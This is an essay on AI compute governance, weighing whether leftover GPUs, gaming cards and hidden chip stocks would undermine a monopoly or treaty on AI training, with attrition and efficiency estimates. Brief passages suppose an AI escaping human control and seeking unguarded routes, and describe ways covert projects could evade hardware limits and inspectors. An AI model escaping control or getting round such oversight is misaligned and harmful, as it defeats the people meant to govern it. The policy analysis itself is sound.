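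Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, gives better evidence about lasting damage. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 19,319 of its older GPUs. Over nearly seven years, 4,220 of them (22%) had one of two faults that often led to replacement. That is roughly 3.5% a year, though the true rate was probably a little higher because some GPUs weren't in use the whole time. Both faults were signs of failing resistors, so a defect in that design may explain much of the total.

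Cooling made a big difference to how long GPUs lasted. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, which covers more than 100,000 GPU-years, links failures closely to how well each GPU shed heat. Goedecke writes in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that over 90% of the best-cooled GPUs survived six years, while in some warmer positions only a little over 60% did.

BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* repeats the common claim that data-centre GPUs last three years at most. Goedecke traced this claim to an anonymous Google architect, whom an anonymous investor quoted on social media. Google has said that it runs eight-year-old TPUs at full load, and in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said Amazon had never retired an A100 server. Both companies have a reason to make their chips sound durable, but Amazon's first A100s date from 2020, so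 a three-year limit would have shown up by now.

At a constant annual loss, the surviving share of a stock is:

share surviving = (1 − annual loss) ^ years

| Annual loss | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 9% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

The 20% row is a pessimistic case, for owners with poor cooling and no spare parts. The last column is mostly guesswork, because nobody has run AI accelerators for 20 years and losses may speed up with age.

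A covert project that started with 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and lost 20% of what remained each year would have about 21,000 left after ten years. Running at half their rated speed, these could still repeat GPT-4's training computation in about three weeks.

### Second-hand chips and missing support

Chips can keep working after years in a data centre. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2018, that ran for a year. One GPU failed, along with five ordinary processors and two network cards, and another 50 incidents needed only a reset. The team had stress-tested the GPUs beforehand and rejected the weak ones, which probably lowered the failure rate. One failure is also too few to measure that rate, since even if 3% of chips failed each year, a cluster of 128 would have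 about a 10% chance of one failure or none.

By March 2026 these V100s sold for about $60 each, down from $10,000 at launch, and the whole cluster would have cost about $22,000 to build. Its rated speed equals that of just over 16 H100s, which is enough to require registration under MIRI's draft treaty. Sixteen H100s cost $500,000 in 2025, more than 20 times as much. In practice, the cluster was about as fast as eight H100s with an 8-billion-parameter model, but slower than a single H100 with a 70-billion-parameter model. Each V100 has only 16 gigabytes of memory, so the team had to spread the larger model across many chips.

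Gaming cards are usually used less heavily than data-centre chips. BGR says they last up to eight years with regular care, but they can last longer. The GTX 1060, released in 2016, was still in Steam's survey of gaming PCs in 2025. Goedecke says graphics cards seem to work even after years of cryptocurrency mining. A covert project could also keep spare chips switched off, which would presumably make them last longer.

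Losing the maker's support causes more trouble for new software than for old. In August 2025, Nvidia released version 13 of CUDA, the software that AI programs use to run on its chips, and dropped support for the V100's generation. As with drivers, owners can keep the old version. *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) quotes Nvidia's finance chief crediting CUDA with keeping GPUs shipped six years earlier in full use. Ending updates would therefore probably shorten chips' useful lives, though skilled owners can write their own software, as Cao's team did.

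Owners can take spare parts from broken machines. Seven of the eight parts that failed in Cao's cluster were ordinary processors and network cards, which a monopolist would struggle to keep off the market.

### Broken or just uneconomic?

Companies often stop using chips for their most demanding work long before the chips break. Epoch AI looked at five modern AI chip designs and found a median of 3.9 years between a design's release and the last leading model trained on it.

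Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains why a working chip can become worthless. A data centre has a limited power supply, and a newer chip earns more from each kilowatt. Eventually, powering and cooling an H100 could cost more than its output sells for. An analyst quoted by SpaceDaily says AI chips lose 85% to 90% of their market value within three to four years.

A determined covert user would care less about this. Cao's 128 V100s draw about 38 kilowatts at full load. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about $34,000 a year, more than the cluster itself cost. A cloud company would probably scrap the chips at that price, but a group with no other way to get AI would probably pay it.

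Obsolescence could even help such a group. Princeton CITP doubts that there are enough buyers for the old chips at meaningful prices. If it is right, millions of working accelerators could become very cheap, unless the big data-centre companies destroy the chips they retire.

### How consumer hardware is changing

New consumer devices keep adding to the stock. The table shows Nvidia's top gaming card from each of its last three generations, with its launch price.

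| Card | Release | Price | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Speed per dollar (billion FLOP/s) | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTX 3090 | September 2020 | $1,499 | 71 | 47 | 24 GB |
| RTX 4090 | October 2022 | $1,599 | 165 | 103 | 24 GB |
| RTX 5090 | January 2025 | $1,999 | 209.5 | 105 | 32 GB |

Speed grew by about 28% a year over this period, speed per dollar by 20% and memory by only 7%. Nearly all the improvement in speed per dollar came with the RTX 4090. Data-centre chips improved faster. Nvidia's B200 is 18 times as fast as the V100, which came out less than seven years earlier. The devices in people's homes also lag behind those on sale, since most owners keep a card for several years.

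Memory has grown faster in desktops that share it between the main processor and the graphics processor. The largest Mac Studio had 192 gigabytes in 2023 and 512 gigabytes in 2025, when it cost about $9,500. Matching that memory would take 16 RTX 5090 cards, which would cost $32,000 at the launch price. These desktops calculate much more slowly than a stack of gaming cards, so they expand the range of models people can run at home more than the range they can train.

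The memory shortage of 2026 has interrupted these trends. Data centres and consumer devices compete for output from the same few memory makers, and BGR blames AI data centres for shortages and higher prices of PC parts. In December 2025, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory under its consumer brand, Crucial, to concentrate on larger customers. The shortage probably means fewer new large-memory machines for a year or two. But it also gives people a reason to keep and repair their old ones, and memory makers are building new factories, so the shortage would help a monopolist only briefly.

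### How fast the computation needed is falling

Better training methods and data reduce the computation needed to reach a given ability. Astral Codex Ten counts this among the main risks to Plan A, because AIs that need a city-sized data centre today may later need only the hardware of a university department.

Several estimates put the fall at three- to fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three: a halving every eight months from Epoch AI (2.8-fold a year), about threefold a year from a study of AI prices, and about fourfold from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates 3.5-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives four- to eightfold, but one of its 95% intervals runs from no improvement to tenfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also finds a rate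 of several times a year but warns against trusting the exact figures.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports much higher rates. For each score level on the Intelligence Index, its author measured how quickly the training computation needed to reach it fell. The results have a weighted average of 60-fold a year and a median of 16-fold, and the author expects about 20-fold over the next year. A thousandfold reduction takes a little over six years at threefold a year and a little over two years at 20-fold.

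Distillation could explain part of this gap, because the computation counted for a distilled model excludes what was used to train the larger model it learned from. Progress from distillation would slow if a monopolist cut off access to its models.

Some methods also help large developers much more than small ones. If a new design halves the computation needed for a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in scale, it would cut the requirement 64-fold at 10²⁵ FLOP. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress is of this kind. Frontier developers have gained efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, while progress on small models has been much slower, closer to the rate at which hardware improves. The main example in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* is the switch from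 the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, the basis of today's language models.

If this is right, the threefold trend should weaken as the computation needed for a given ability falls towards what a small group can afford, because the methods driving the trend work less well at that scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* didn't have enough data to test this.

### How many devices would it take?

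Rearranging the earlier formula for training time gives the number of devices:

devices needed = required FLOP ÷ (FLOP/s per device × share achieved × time allowed)

Take Grok 4's training total of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a phone rated at 3 trillion FLOP/s, 5% of that speed achieved, and 100 days:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10¹² × 0.05 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 386 million phones

Plan A's estimate of 5–10% of the world's phones and computers gives a similar number. If there are about 5 billion of them, the middle of that range is 375 million. Suppose the computation needed falls threefold a year while devices get 25% faster. The number of devices needed then falls by a factor of 3 × 1.25 = 3.75 a year, and reaches 10,000 in about eight years. The table repeats the calculation with other assumed rates.

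| Case | Computation needed falls | Devices get faster by | Devices needed after 8 years | Years to reach 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recent trends | 3-fold a year | 25% a year | 9,600 | 8 |
| No faster consumer devices | 3-fold | 0% | 57,000 | 10 |
| Research ban | 1.5-fold | 10% | 6.8 million | 21 |
| Strict research ban, no faster devices | 1.2-fold | 0% | 87 million | 58 |
| MIRI author's expected rate | 20-fold | 25% | Less than 1 | 3 |

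The last row probably extends these trends too far, since it implies that in eight years a single phone could repeat Grok 4's training in about six hours, which is hard to believe. The rate of progress in the first row may also be too fast, if many improvements only work at large scale. And the formula assumes that 5% of the devices' speed is achievable, which slow links could prevent.

Stopping improvements in consumer devices would delay the problem by less than two years, compared with decades for slowing research. A ban might slow research a good deal if it came with limits on computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* points out that developers need large amounts of computation both to discover which methods work at scale and to use them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* goes further and ties progress directly to computing power, so that if computing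 power grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete does too. But nobody has tried such a ban, and Astral Codex Ten suggests that stopping progress could require measures that look authoritarian. The 1.5-fold and 1.2-fold rates are guesses.

Old accelerators would become a danger well before phones did. If recent trends continue, a task that now takes as much compute as training Grok 4 would need about 8 × 10²² FLOP in eight years. Eighteen H100s running at half speed could do that in 100 days, whereas the same task would take about 117,000 of them today.

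Attrition does little to offset this. To cancel out a threefold annual gain in efficiency, a stock would have to lose two thirds of its chips every year. Even a 1.2-fold gain would require an annual loss of 17%. If 9% of the chips were lost each year, the stock would become less able to train a given model only if efficiency improved by less than about 10% a year.

### A fixed danger or a moving frontier

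Owners of old hardware will find it harder to keep up with the leading developers over time. The computation behind leading models has grown about fivefold a year. If devices get a quarter faster each year and everyone benefits equally from better methods, the number of devices needed to match the frontier grows fourfold a year. An initial requirement of 375 million devices would rise to 1.5 billion after one year and 6 billion after two, more than all the phones and computers in the world. If better methods help large developers more, the number grows even faster.

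The same thing happens to old accelerators. Epoch AI finds that older generations of Nvidia chips tend to fall below half of the total computing power of Nvidia's chips about four years after their introduction, simply because Nvidia sells so many new ones.

This is somewhat reassuring for a monopolist that wants commercial or military superiority. One that fears an engineered virus or an AI that escapes human control has to worry about others reaching a fixed level of capability, since being far ahead doesn't make either threat harmless. Better defences might raise that level for some threats, such as hacking. The monopolist's lead also depends on continuing to improve its own AI. If it paused, perhaps for safety reasons, others could catch up.

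### What if someone finds a much better algorithm?

All these rates describe gradual improvement, but some researchers think today's methods are very wasteful and that a new kind of algorithm could make modest hardware sufficient almost at once.

They can point to the human brain, which learns from far less text than a language model does. In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about the rated speed of one H100, is probably enough to match the brain's abilities. Over the first 20 years of life, that adds up to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly the compute used to train Covenant-72B. About 700 RTX 5090s running at half their rated speed could do that much in 100 days. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary by several orders of magnitude, and the 20-year total leaves out whatever evolution built in before birth. Still, the comparison suggests that training methods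 could become much more efficient than they are today.

The usual reply is that such jumps at small scale have been rare. People have tried to copy the brain's methods for decades without producing anything that competes with large models. The transformer comes closest to being a counterexample, because a team at Google developed it in 2017 on a single machine with eight GPUs. But its advantage over earlier designs grew with scale, so it made large amounts of hardware more valuable.

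This is a good reason to think a jump is unlikely in any one year, but a weaker reason to rely on one never happening. A 1% chance each year would add up to 18% over 20 years. The historical record also comes almost entirely from human researchers, but anyone with a good open-weight model could now have it search for new algorithms. A monopolist would probably get little warning, because experiments on eight GPUs look much like any other use of them. Even eight H100s are half the number at which MIRI's draft treaty would require registration.

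## Could the remaining hardware be safely ignored?

A monopolist that only has to stay ahead could probably ignore the world's gaming cards, and even a few hundred thousand hidden accelerators, once it controlled nearly all the large data centres. The hidden chips would be well under 1% of the total, too few for a rival to catch up quickly. But someone who wants an AI to help with a biological or cyber attack doesn't have to catch up, and may need only one computer.

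Some hardware will inevitably be missed, because smuggled chips leave poor records and a single gaming PC leaves almost none. MIRI's draft treaty tolerates hardware that is too slow to train a dangerous model, while Plan A accepts some hidden chips because there would be too few to win a race.

### What MIRI would leave alone

The draft by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents at one site without monitoring, and train a model with up to 10²² FLOP without permission. Above that level, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The draft would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP. For further training of existing models, the limit would be 10²³ FLOP, because people already have the weights of many such models and can't be stopped from using them.

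The limit on chips is there to make breaking the limits on training impractically slow. If each H100 has a rated speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and achieves half of it:

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

10²² ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) = 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks

| Total computation | What it means | Time on 16 H100s (16-bit) | Time on 16 H100s (8-bit) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring begin | 14 days | 7 days |
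| 10²³ FLOP | Limit on retraining existing models | 145 days | 72 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Limit on training new models | 4 years | 2 years |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Training total for Grok 4 | Nearly 2,000 years | Nearly 1,000 years |

Scher and colleagues base their figures on 8-bit arithmetic. That seems the better guide, because developers can now train models at that precision and every 8-bit operation counts in full under the draft.

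On these figures, secretly training a large new model on a permitted cluster looks impractical, but retraining an old one doesn't. An owner could pass the 10²³ FLOP limit in about ten weeks, and many useful changes need far less compute. The 26-minute run that produced s1-32B used roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a thousandth of the level at which monitoring would begin.

MIRI has since tightened the definition of a cluster. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (MIRI, 2026) explains that the original version did too little to stop many small sites from training a model together. The new version adds a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this would nearly double the cost of such a secret project and force it to use five times as many sites, giving inspectors and whistleblowers more chances to expose it. The change also affects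 gaming cards, since about 75 RTX 5090s are needed to match the rated speed of 16 H100s, but only 40 to reach the memory limit.

### Is the limit too strict?

Some readers of the draft think 16 H100s is too low. The largest training runs of 2025 caused no catastrophe, they argue, and 16 H100s would need about 2,000 years to repeat one. Suppose methods become ten times more efficient and the treaty allows 64 H100s:

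2,000 years ÷ 10 ÷ 4 = 50 years

The tenfold allowance is the weak step in this argument. If the computation needed keeps falling threefold a year, it will fall tenfold in about two years, but Scher and colleagues want the treaty to be able to last for decades. They also want to keep new models far below Grok 4's level. With 8-bit arithmetic, 64 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ limit in six months.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues for caution, partly because nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when the right decision is to brake hard. It also expects a treaty to take a year or two to come into effect, and by then a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a more capable model than it does today. But MIRI admits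 that its thresholds are a gamble and that authorities probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s.

Others doubt that any hardware limit could be strict enough. If someone found a way to build superintelligence with 10²⁰ FLOP, one H100 at its rated speed could do it in 28 hours. No government could enforce a limit that low, so a sensible plan would have to work without one. Scher and colleagues would ban research that might lead to such a method, and they suggest that the chip limit could fall to eight H100-equivalents if necessary, but only the research ban would help much if one H100 were enough.

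The limit would affect few households. MIRI's *Summary* says that 16 H100s is about what a well-funded university laboratory has, and that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. That ratio is right for the best gaming cards, but a mid-range card has only about a thirtieth of an H100's speed. Even under the new memory limit, someone could own 100 typical 12-gigabyte cards without having to register them.

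### Why exempt gaming cards?

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report on international security, argues that governments could probably exempt consumer GPUs altogether. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone will ever train a model that is powerful for its time across a large number of home computers. A state or large company could instead gather the cards in one place, but it would have to buy a conspicuous share of the world's supply, and inspectors would probably notice the cards in its data centres.

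That leaves criminals and terrorists who use a few cards to run or fine-tune a model. Aarne and Petrie expect them to pose little threat, because they would be unlikely to obtain a powerful model's weights if developers kept the weights on protected chips. This is the weakest part of their case, since some developers publish their weights and the best open models are only months behind closed ones. Exempting this hardware would be safer if a monopolist had stopped new open releases, but the old models would still be in circulation.

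Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that even a few consumer cards might be a serious threat. Recalling the cards already sold would probably be impractical, so governments would have to rely on police and intelligence agencies that use AI themselves. The exemption is therefore based partly on the lack of a good alternative, and the cards may still be dangerous.

The report also suggests that a search for hidden accelerators should continue until the unaccounted stock is comparable to other marginal sources of computing power, such as consumer chips. Aarne and Petrie think governments could achieve this. But if "comparable" means equal rated speed, the standard is too lenient, because 700,000 H100s in a few well-connected clusters could train a far larger model than 4 million high-end gaming cards with the same total rated speed.

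### Plan A's hidden project

Plan A considers what would happen if China secretly kept some of its chips. In that scenario, around half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research at the start of 2029. The covert project has 500,000, which gives it 0.5% as much computing power as everyone else devotes to research. In a summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones.

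The branch implies that the covert project would reach superintelligence in about 2044, some 14 years after the pause takes full effect. Some readers were puzzled that it would take so long, because without a pause the scenario expects superintelligence about a year after that point. The AI Futures Project replies that progress depends heavily on computing power, and the covert project would have very little.

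Fourteen years is about what you would get if the speed of research grew with the square root of computing power:

1 year × √(100 million ÷ 500,000) ≈ 14 years

This is much simpler than Plan A's own model, but it gives an idea of how sensitive the answer is. Plan A's Covert Project Supplement estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times the figure in the branch. The estimate assumes that China begins a year before the agreement and that the United States carries out its side competently. It doesn't allow for the chance that someone discovers the project later.

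| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | Share of 200 million | Years needed (square root) | Years needed (cube root) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 22 | 8 |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 14 | 6 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 8 | 4 |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 6 | 3 |

If research depends less on computing power, as assumed in the last column, a project that hid 2.8 million H100-equivalents would need only about three years, which is too short to ignore.

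The AI Futures Project says its team had differing intuitions about covert projects and is still very uncertain. It is more confident about 2040, by which time it expects lie detectors and better ways of auditing data centres to have shown that no covert project exists. It is less confident if the agreement starts late, because a covert project would be much more dangerous if AI could already do most AI research.

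Leaks could also speed up a covert project. Plan A would require companies to publish their AI research, so a covert project would get many new algorithms without having to develop them. To limit this, the open projects would try to improve mainly by using more chips, which a covert project couldn't copy. A monopolist could instead keep its algorithms secret, but would then have to protect them from theft. RAND ranks algorithmic insights among the most strategically valuable assets in AI and warns that stealing them could save a rival years of work.

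Secrecy can also make theft more attractive. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that Anthropic's Mythos model wasn't available for outsiders to test, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. He also said that AI companies had a backlog of thousands of newly discovered software vulnerabilities, which made the companies even more tempting targets. Stolen weights would be especially useful to a covert project because they would let it skip training. At about 50 chips per copy, 500,000 H100s could run 10,000 copies of a stolen model at once.

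Plan A's ratio of 200 to 1 also depends on the United States and China both declaring their large data centres. An American monopolist that controlled every accelerator at home but none abroad would have about 36 million of the world's 50 million H100-equivalents, leaving 14 million abroad. By the square-root rule, foreign developers who pooled their chips could do a year of the monopolist's research in about 19 months. These developers would be competing openly, so finding every hidden chip in the United States wouldn't stop them.

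The danger from a given number of hidden chips depends on how many chips everyone else has. A covert project with 100,000 accelerators would gain little advantage in a world with 200 million, but it might lead the field if governments had destroyed most of the world's chips to stop AI development.

### Overtaking a rival or doing harm

Aarne and Petrie argue that controlling the most advanced AI of the day is probably enough. Better methods help everyone, so people with more chips stay ahead, and they can use their stronger AI to defend against what weaker AI can do. Scher and colleagues think this is too optimistic, because some attacks, possibly including biological weapons, may be much cheaper than any defence against them. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers might get capable AI before everyone had secured their systems.

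Whether the remaining hardware can be safely ignored depends largely on how long defenders have to prepare. If models that run on one gaming card still lag the best models by 6 to 12 months, a monopolist would have about that long to prepare after its own AI gained a new ability. That is enough time to fix many software flaws, but it is less adequate for a new disease. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, and most of the world waited longer for a dose. Stopping new open-weight releases would lengthen the warning period, but only for abilities that existing models lack. MIRI notes that AI companies have begun to say they can't rule out that their models would substantially help a novice develop biological or chemical weapons.

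A hidden cluster can produce a dangerous model even if it is far behind the leading developers. In 100 days at half their rated 16-bit speed, 500,000 H100s would perform about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the computation used to train leading models keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs of 2029 will use roughly 150 times as much. But 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP is still four times Grok 4's total, and by 2029 the hidden cluster's operators would also have better methods than those used for Grok 4.

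The risk from lone attackers depends more on how many people own suitable hardware than on the hardware's combined speed. Suppose that each year one in a million owners of high-end gaming cards tried to use AI for a major attack. With 4 million owners, that would be four attempts a year. If the authorities removed 99% of the cards at random, there would be one attempt every 25 years. But a buyback wouldn't be random, because the most determined owners would keep their cards. If the remaining owners were ten times as likely as the average owner to attempt an attack, there would be one every two and a half years. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how collecting hardware could greatly reduce this danger without ending it.

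### What could a monopolist guard instead?

Controls on chips can't detect a malicious purpose. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a model looking for flaws in a computer system, which involves the same work whether the user wants to fix or exploit them. An enforcer could instead guard the things an attacker needs besides AI.

Someone using AI to plan a biological attack still needs genetic material, equipment and somewhere to work. Governments can require companies that make DNA to check their orders and customers, and can inspect laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. These measures work regardless of where the attacker got the AI, but they have gaps if suppliers in some countries don't take part.

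A monopolist with the best AI could defend against cyber attacks by finding and fixing flaws in widely used software before anyone else found them. But publishing a fix can help attackers until users install it, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. Defending software, like disabling chips remotely, therefore depends on owners accepting updates.

Neither measure would protect much against an AI that escaped human control, which is MIRI's main fear. Such an AI could look for a route that nobody had thought to guard, and if it were far more capable than people, it would probably find one. Stopping anyone from creating it seems much safer than trying to contain it afterwards.

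To stop a rival from building advanced AI, a monopolist could watch researchers as well as chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. Aarne and Petrie suggest that intelligence agencies could look for researchers whose behaviour changes suddenly, since this might mean they have joined a secret project. MIRI proposes making it illegal to help with banned research in another country, discouraging experts from travelling to states outside the treaty, and funding safer jobs for former AI developers. These measures become less useful as AI takes over more of the research, because a covert project would then need fewer experts.

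Nobody has a comparable list of people who might misuse a model at home. A monitoring system that checked all 4 million owners of high-end cards and wrongly flagged 1% of them would cast suspicion on 40,000 innocent people to find perhaps four attackers. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make technical surveillance cheap but will also flood agencies with disinformation and noise, making human informants more important. But a person working alone may not have told anyone who could inform on them.

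Leaving hardware alone could therefore lead to more surveillance of people. A government that exempted gaming cards but read their owners' messages would arguably intrude on them more than one that registered the cards. Checking DNA orders and securing software would intrude on far fewer people, so these are better substitutes for hardware control where they work. The American think tank IFP treats defence and monitoring as complementary. It recommends that the United States invest in resilience to AI and that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power without other countries' help.

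### When ignoring the remainder is safe

If a monopolist worries only about being overtaken, it can tolerate a small amount of hardware outside its control as long as it controls nearly all the world's large data centres, keeps improving its own AI, and protects its weights and algorithms. Failing at any of these could let a rival close the gap. Even if it meets all three conditions, it would be worth looking for hidden clusters of more than a few thousand accelerators, because estimates of how slowly a covert project would progress are so uncertain.

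If the monopolist also worries about attacks, it can safely ignore the remaining hardware only while at least one of two conditions holds. Either the AI that people can run or train on that hardware can't help them cause a catastrophe, or every such attack also needs something that the authorities can reliably guard. The monopolist could partly check the first condition by fine-tuning the best open-weight models on ordinary gaming cards and testing what the models can do. It would have to repeat the tests as owners found better ways to use the same hardware.

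An exemption for hardware below MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents could soon become unsafe. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, the limit would have to fall to about 5 H100-equivalents after one year and 0.6 after three to offer the same protection. Within four years, it would have to be low enough to restrict a single RTX 5090.

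## What would limits on future consumer hardware involve?

An enforcer could limit the computing power of new consumer devices, or make manufacturers sell chips that can't train AI. A limit on computing power would be fairly easy to police because few companies make advanced chips, but it would gain the enforcer only a few months if AI research continued at its recent pace. Chips that can't train AI would help more, but nobody has shown how to build them so that they still handle games and local AI well.

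### Plan A's trigger

Plan A would leave consumer devices alone at first. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, explains on Astral Codex Ten that this might have to change if production seemed on track to roughly double. Plan A estimates that a frontier training run needs 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. That share would then fall to 2.5–5%, which somebody might be able to gather unnoticed.

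Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s, or sooner if AI causes an economic boom. Doubling between 2026 and 2035 implies growth of about 8% a year. That rate looks low if production is measured in computing power, because Nvidia's top gaming cards have been getting about 28% faster each year. Even at 20% a year, production would double in less than four years, so an enforcer using this trigger might have to act around 2030.

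The exact date matters less than the pace of AI research. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, preventing a doubling of consumer computing power delays the danger by about eight months. If a research ban slowed that fall to 1.2-fold a year, preventing the same doubling would delay the danger by nearly four years. Limits on consumer hardware therefore make sense mainly alongside limits on research.

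### Production permits

One of Plan A's remedies is cap-and-trade. The government decides how much computing power companies may sell each year and issues permits for that amount. A company needs permits for every chip it sells, and can buy spare permits from other companies. If permits cost $1,000 per H100-equivalent (an invented price), they would add about $3 to the cost of a phone, $30 to a mid-range graphics card and $210 to an RTX 5090.

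A permit market works best when the authorities have few producers to watch. The American market in sulphur dioxide permits began in 1995 with 110 power plants. Even fewer firms make advanced chips. Buyers wouldn't need a licence and would only notice the higher price.

A cap on annual sales doesn't directly limit the number of devices people own:

stock = annual sales × years in use

If a cap let makers sell 10 million H100-equivalents a year and people kept their devices for five years, the stock would settle at 50 million. If higher prices led people to keep their devices for seven years, the stock would rise to 70 million under the same cap.

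Scarcer hardware would also give researchers more reason to find efficient methods. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, argue that the industry's reliance on ever more hardware has marginalised academics and small companies and increased energy use, and they propose cap-and-trade to reward efficiency. For an enforcer worried about home computers, more efficient methods would be a harmful side effect, because they would make those computers dangerous.

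### Chips that can't train AI

Plan A's other remedy is to redesign consumer chips so that nobody can use them to train AI. The government could combine the two remedies by applying the cap only to chips without the redesign.

The difficulty is that training and inference use the same arithmetic. A layer of a model multiplies a table of inputs, X, by a table of weights, W. Training does that too, then multiplies a table of errors, E, by tables it already has:

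running the layer: output = X × W

passing the errors back: E × Wᵀ

working out the change to the weights: Xᵀ × E

Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token and inference only 2, because training requires three matrix multiplications where inference requires one. A chip that multiplies matrices quickly can do all three, and modern graphics also needs a lot of matrix multiplication.

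Designers would therefore have to restrict something other than the multiplication itself.

| Change to the chip | Why it hinders training | What else it harms | How owners might get round it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast arithmetic only at 4 bits | Most training uses 8 or 16 bits | Graphics and video editing | Train with 4-bit numbers |
| Less memory | Training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, while running a 4-bit model takes half a byte | Local AI and video editing | Split the model across many cards |
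| Slow links to other chips | Chips have to exchange updates | Very little at home | Use methods that communicate less |
| An AI model's weights built permanently into the chip | Nobody can change the weights | Owners can't switch to a better model | Use the graphics processor instead |
| Only approved programs run | The maker can refuse training software | Hobby programming and research | Break the approval system |

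Slowing the links between gaming cards looks most promising, because a gamer seldom needs to connect dozens of cards. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes hardware that could limit how many AI accelerators an owner can connect, and manufacturers could build a similar limit into gaming cards.

Export controls have already tested a weaker version of this idea. After the United States restricted sales of chips with fast links to China in 2022, Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 with links less than half as fast. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s by writing software that made better use of the slower links. A gaming card could have far slower links than an H800, but this case suggests that moderately slowing the links mostly creates extra work for good engineers.

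Allowing only approved programs is already normal on iPhones and games consoles. Sony's PlayStation 3, released in 2006, let owners install Linux, and the US Air Force built a supercomputer from about 1,760 of the consoles. Sony removed the option in 2010. Within a year, hackers had worked out Sony's secret key for approving software, because Sony had reused a number that should have been random each time. Newer consoles are more secure, but a PC is harder to lock down. Web browsers, for example, can now use the graphics processor to run programs from any website, so approving the browser would also allow programs that nobody had checked.

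A redesign might keep home computers out of large training runs, but none of the physical changes would do much to prevent fine-tuning with LoRA, which needs only slightly more memory than running the model.

### The ban on new open-weight models

From 2030, Plan A would stop companies in the United States and China from training new open-weight models. Owners of faster consumer devices could then run more copies of old models, but not newer ones. Enforcing the ban would not require searching people's computers, because it would apply only to the few companies that can afford to train such models.

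Alexander accepts that this is a real loss of freedom, though perhaps a small one. He suggests that models could cost $10 billion to train by 2030, and companies might not give away models that expensive. Nobody can stop users from removing the safeguards on a model they have downloaded. To prevent a few companies from controlling AI, Plan A would make developers publish their research instead, so that others with enough hardware could build comparable models. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power.

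Alexander is less confident, because a government could adopt the ban without the rule about publishing research, and a monopolist would have strong reason to do so. But an American monopolist's ban wouldn't bind the Chinese companies that make most open models. The monopolist could order them to block American users, and Alexander expects most foreign companies would comply, although people could get around the block by disguising their location.

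### Would this need a surveillance state?

Alexander argues that it wouldn't. He compares Plan A to the rules on controlled medicines, which he says annoy doctors and patients and sometimes cause shortages, but which most people hardly notice. A month's supply of Xanax, he says, still costs only about $14. He guesses that Plan A would move chipmaking from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden to the 95th. He also points out that in January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to check customers' identities and physical security as part of a policy on selling certain chips to China, and that there was little public protest.

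This argument is strong for data-centre chips, because most buyers are companies that already deal with inspectors. The rules could still do harm if officials used them to favour particular companies, but they wouldn't require anyone to watch private citizens.

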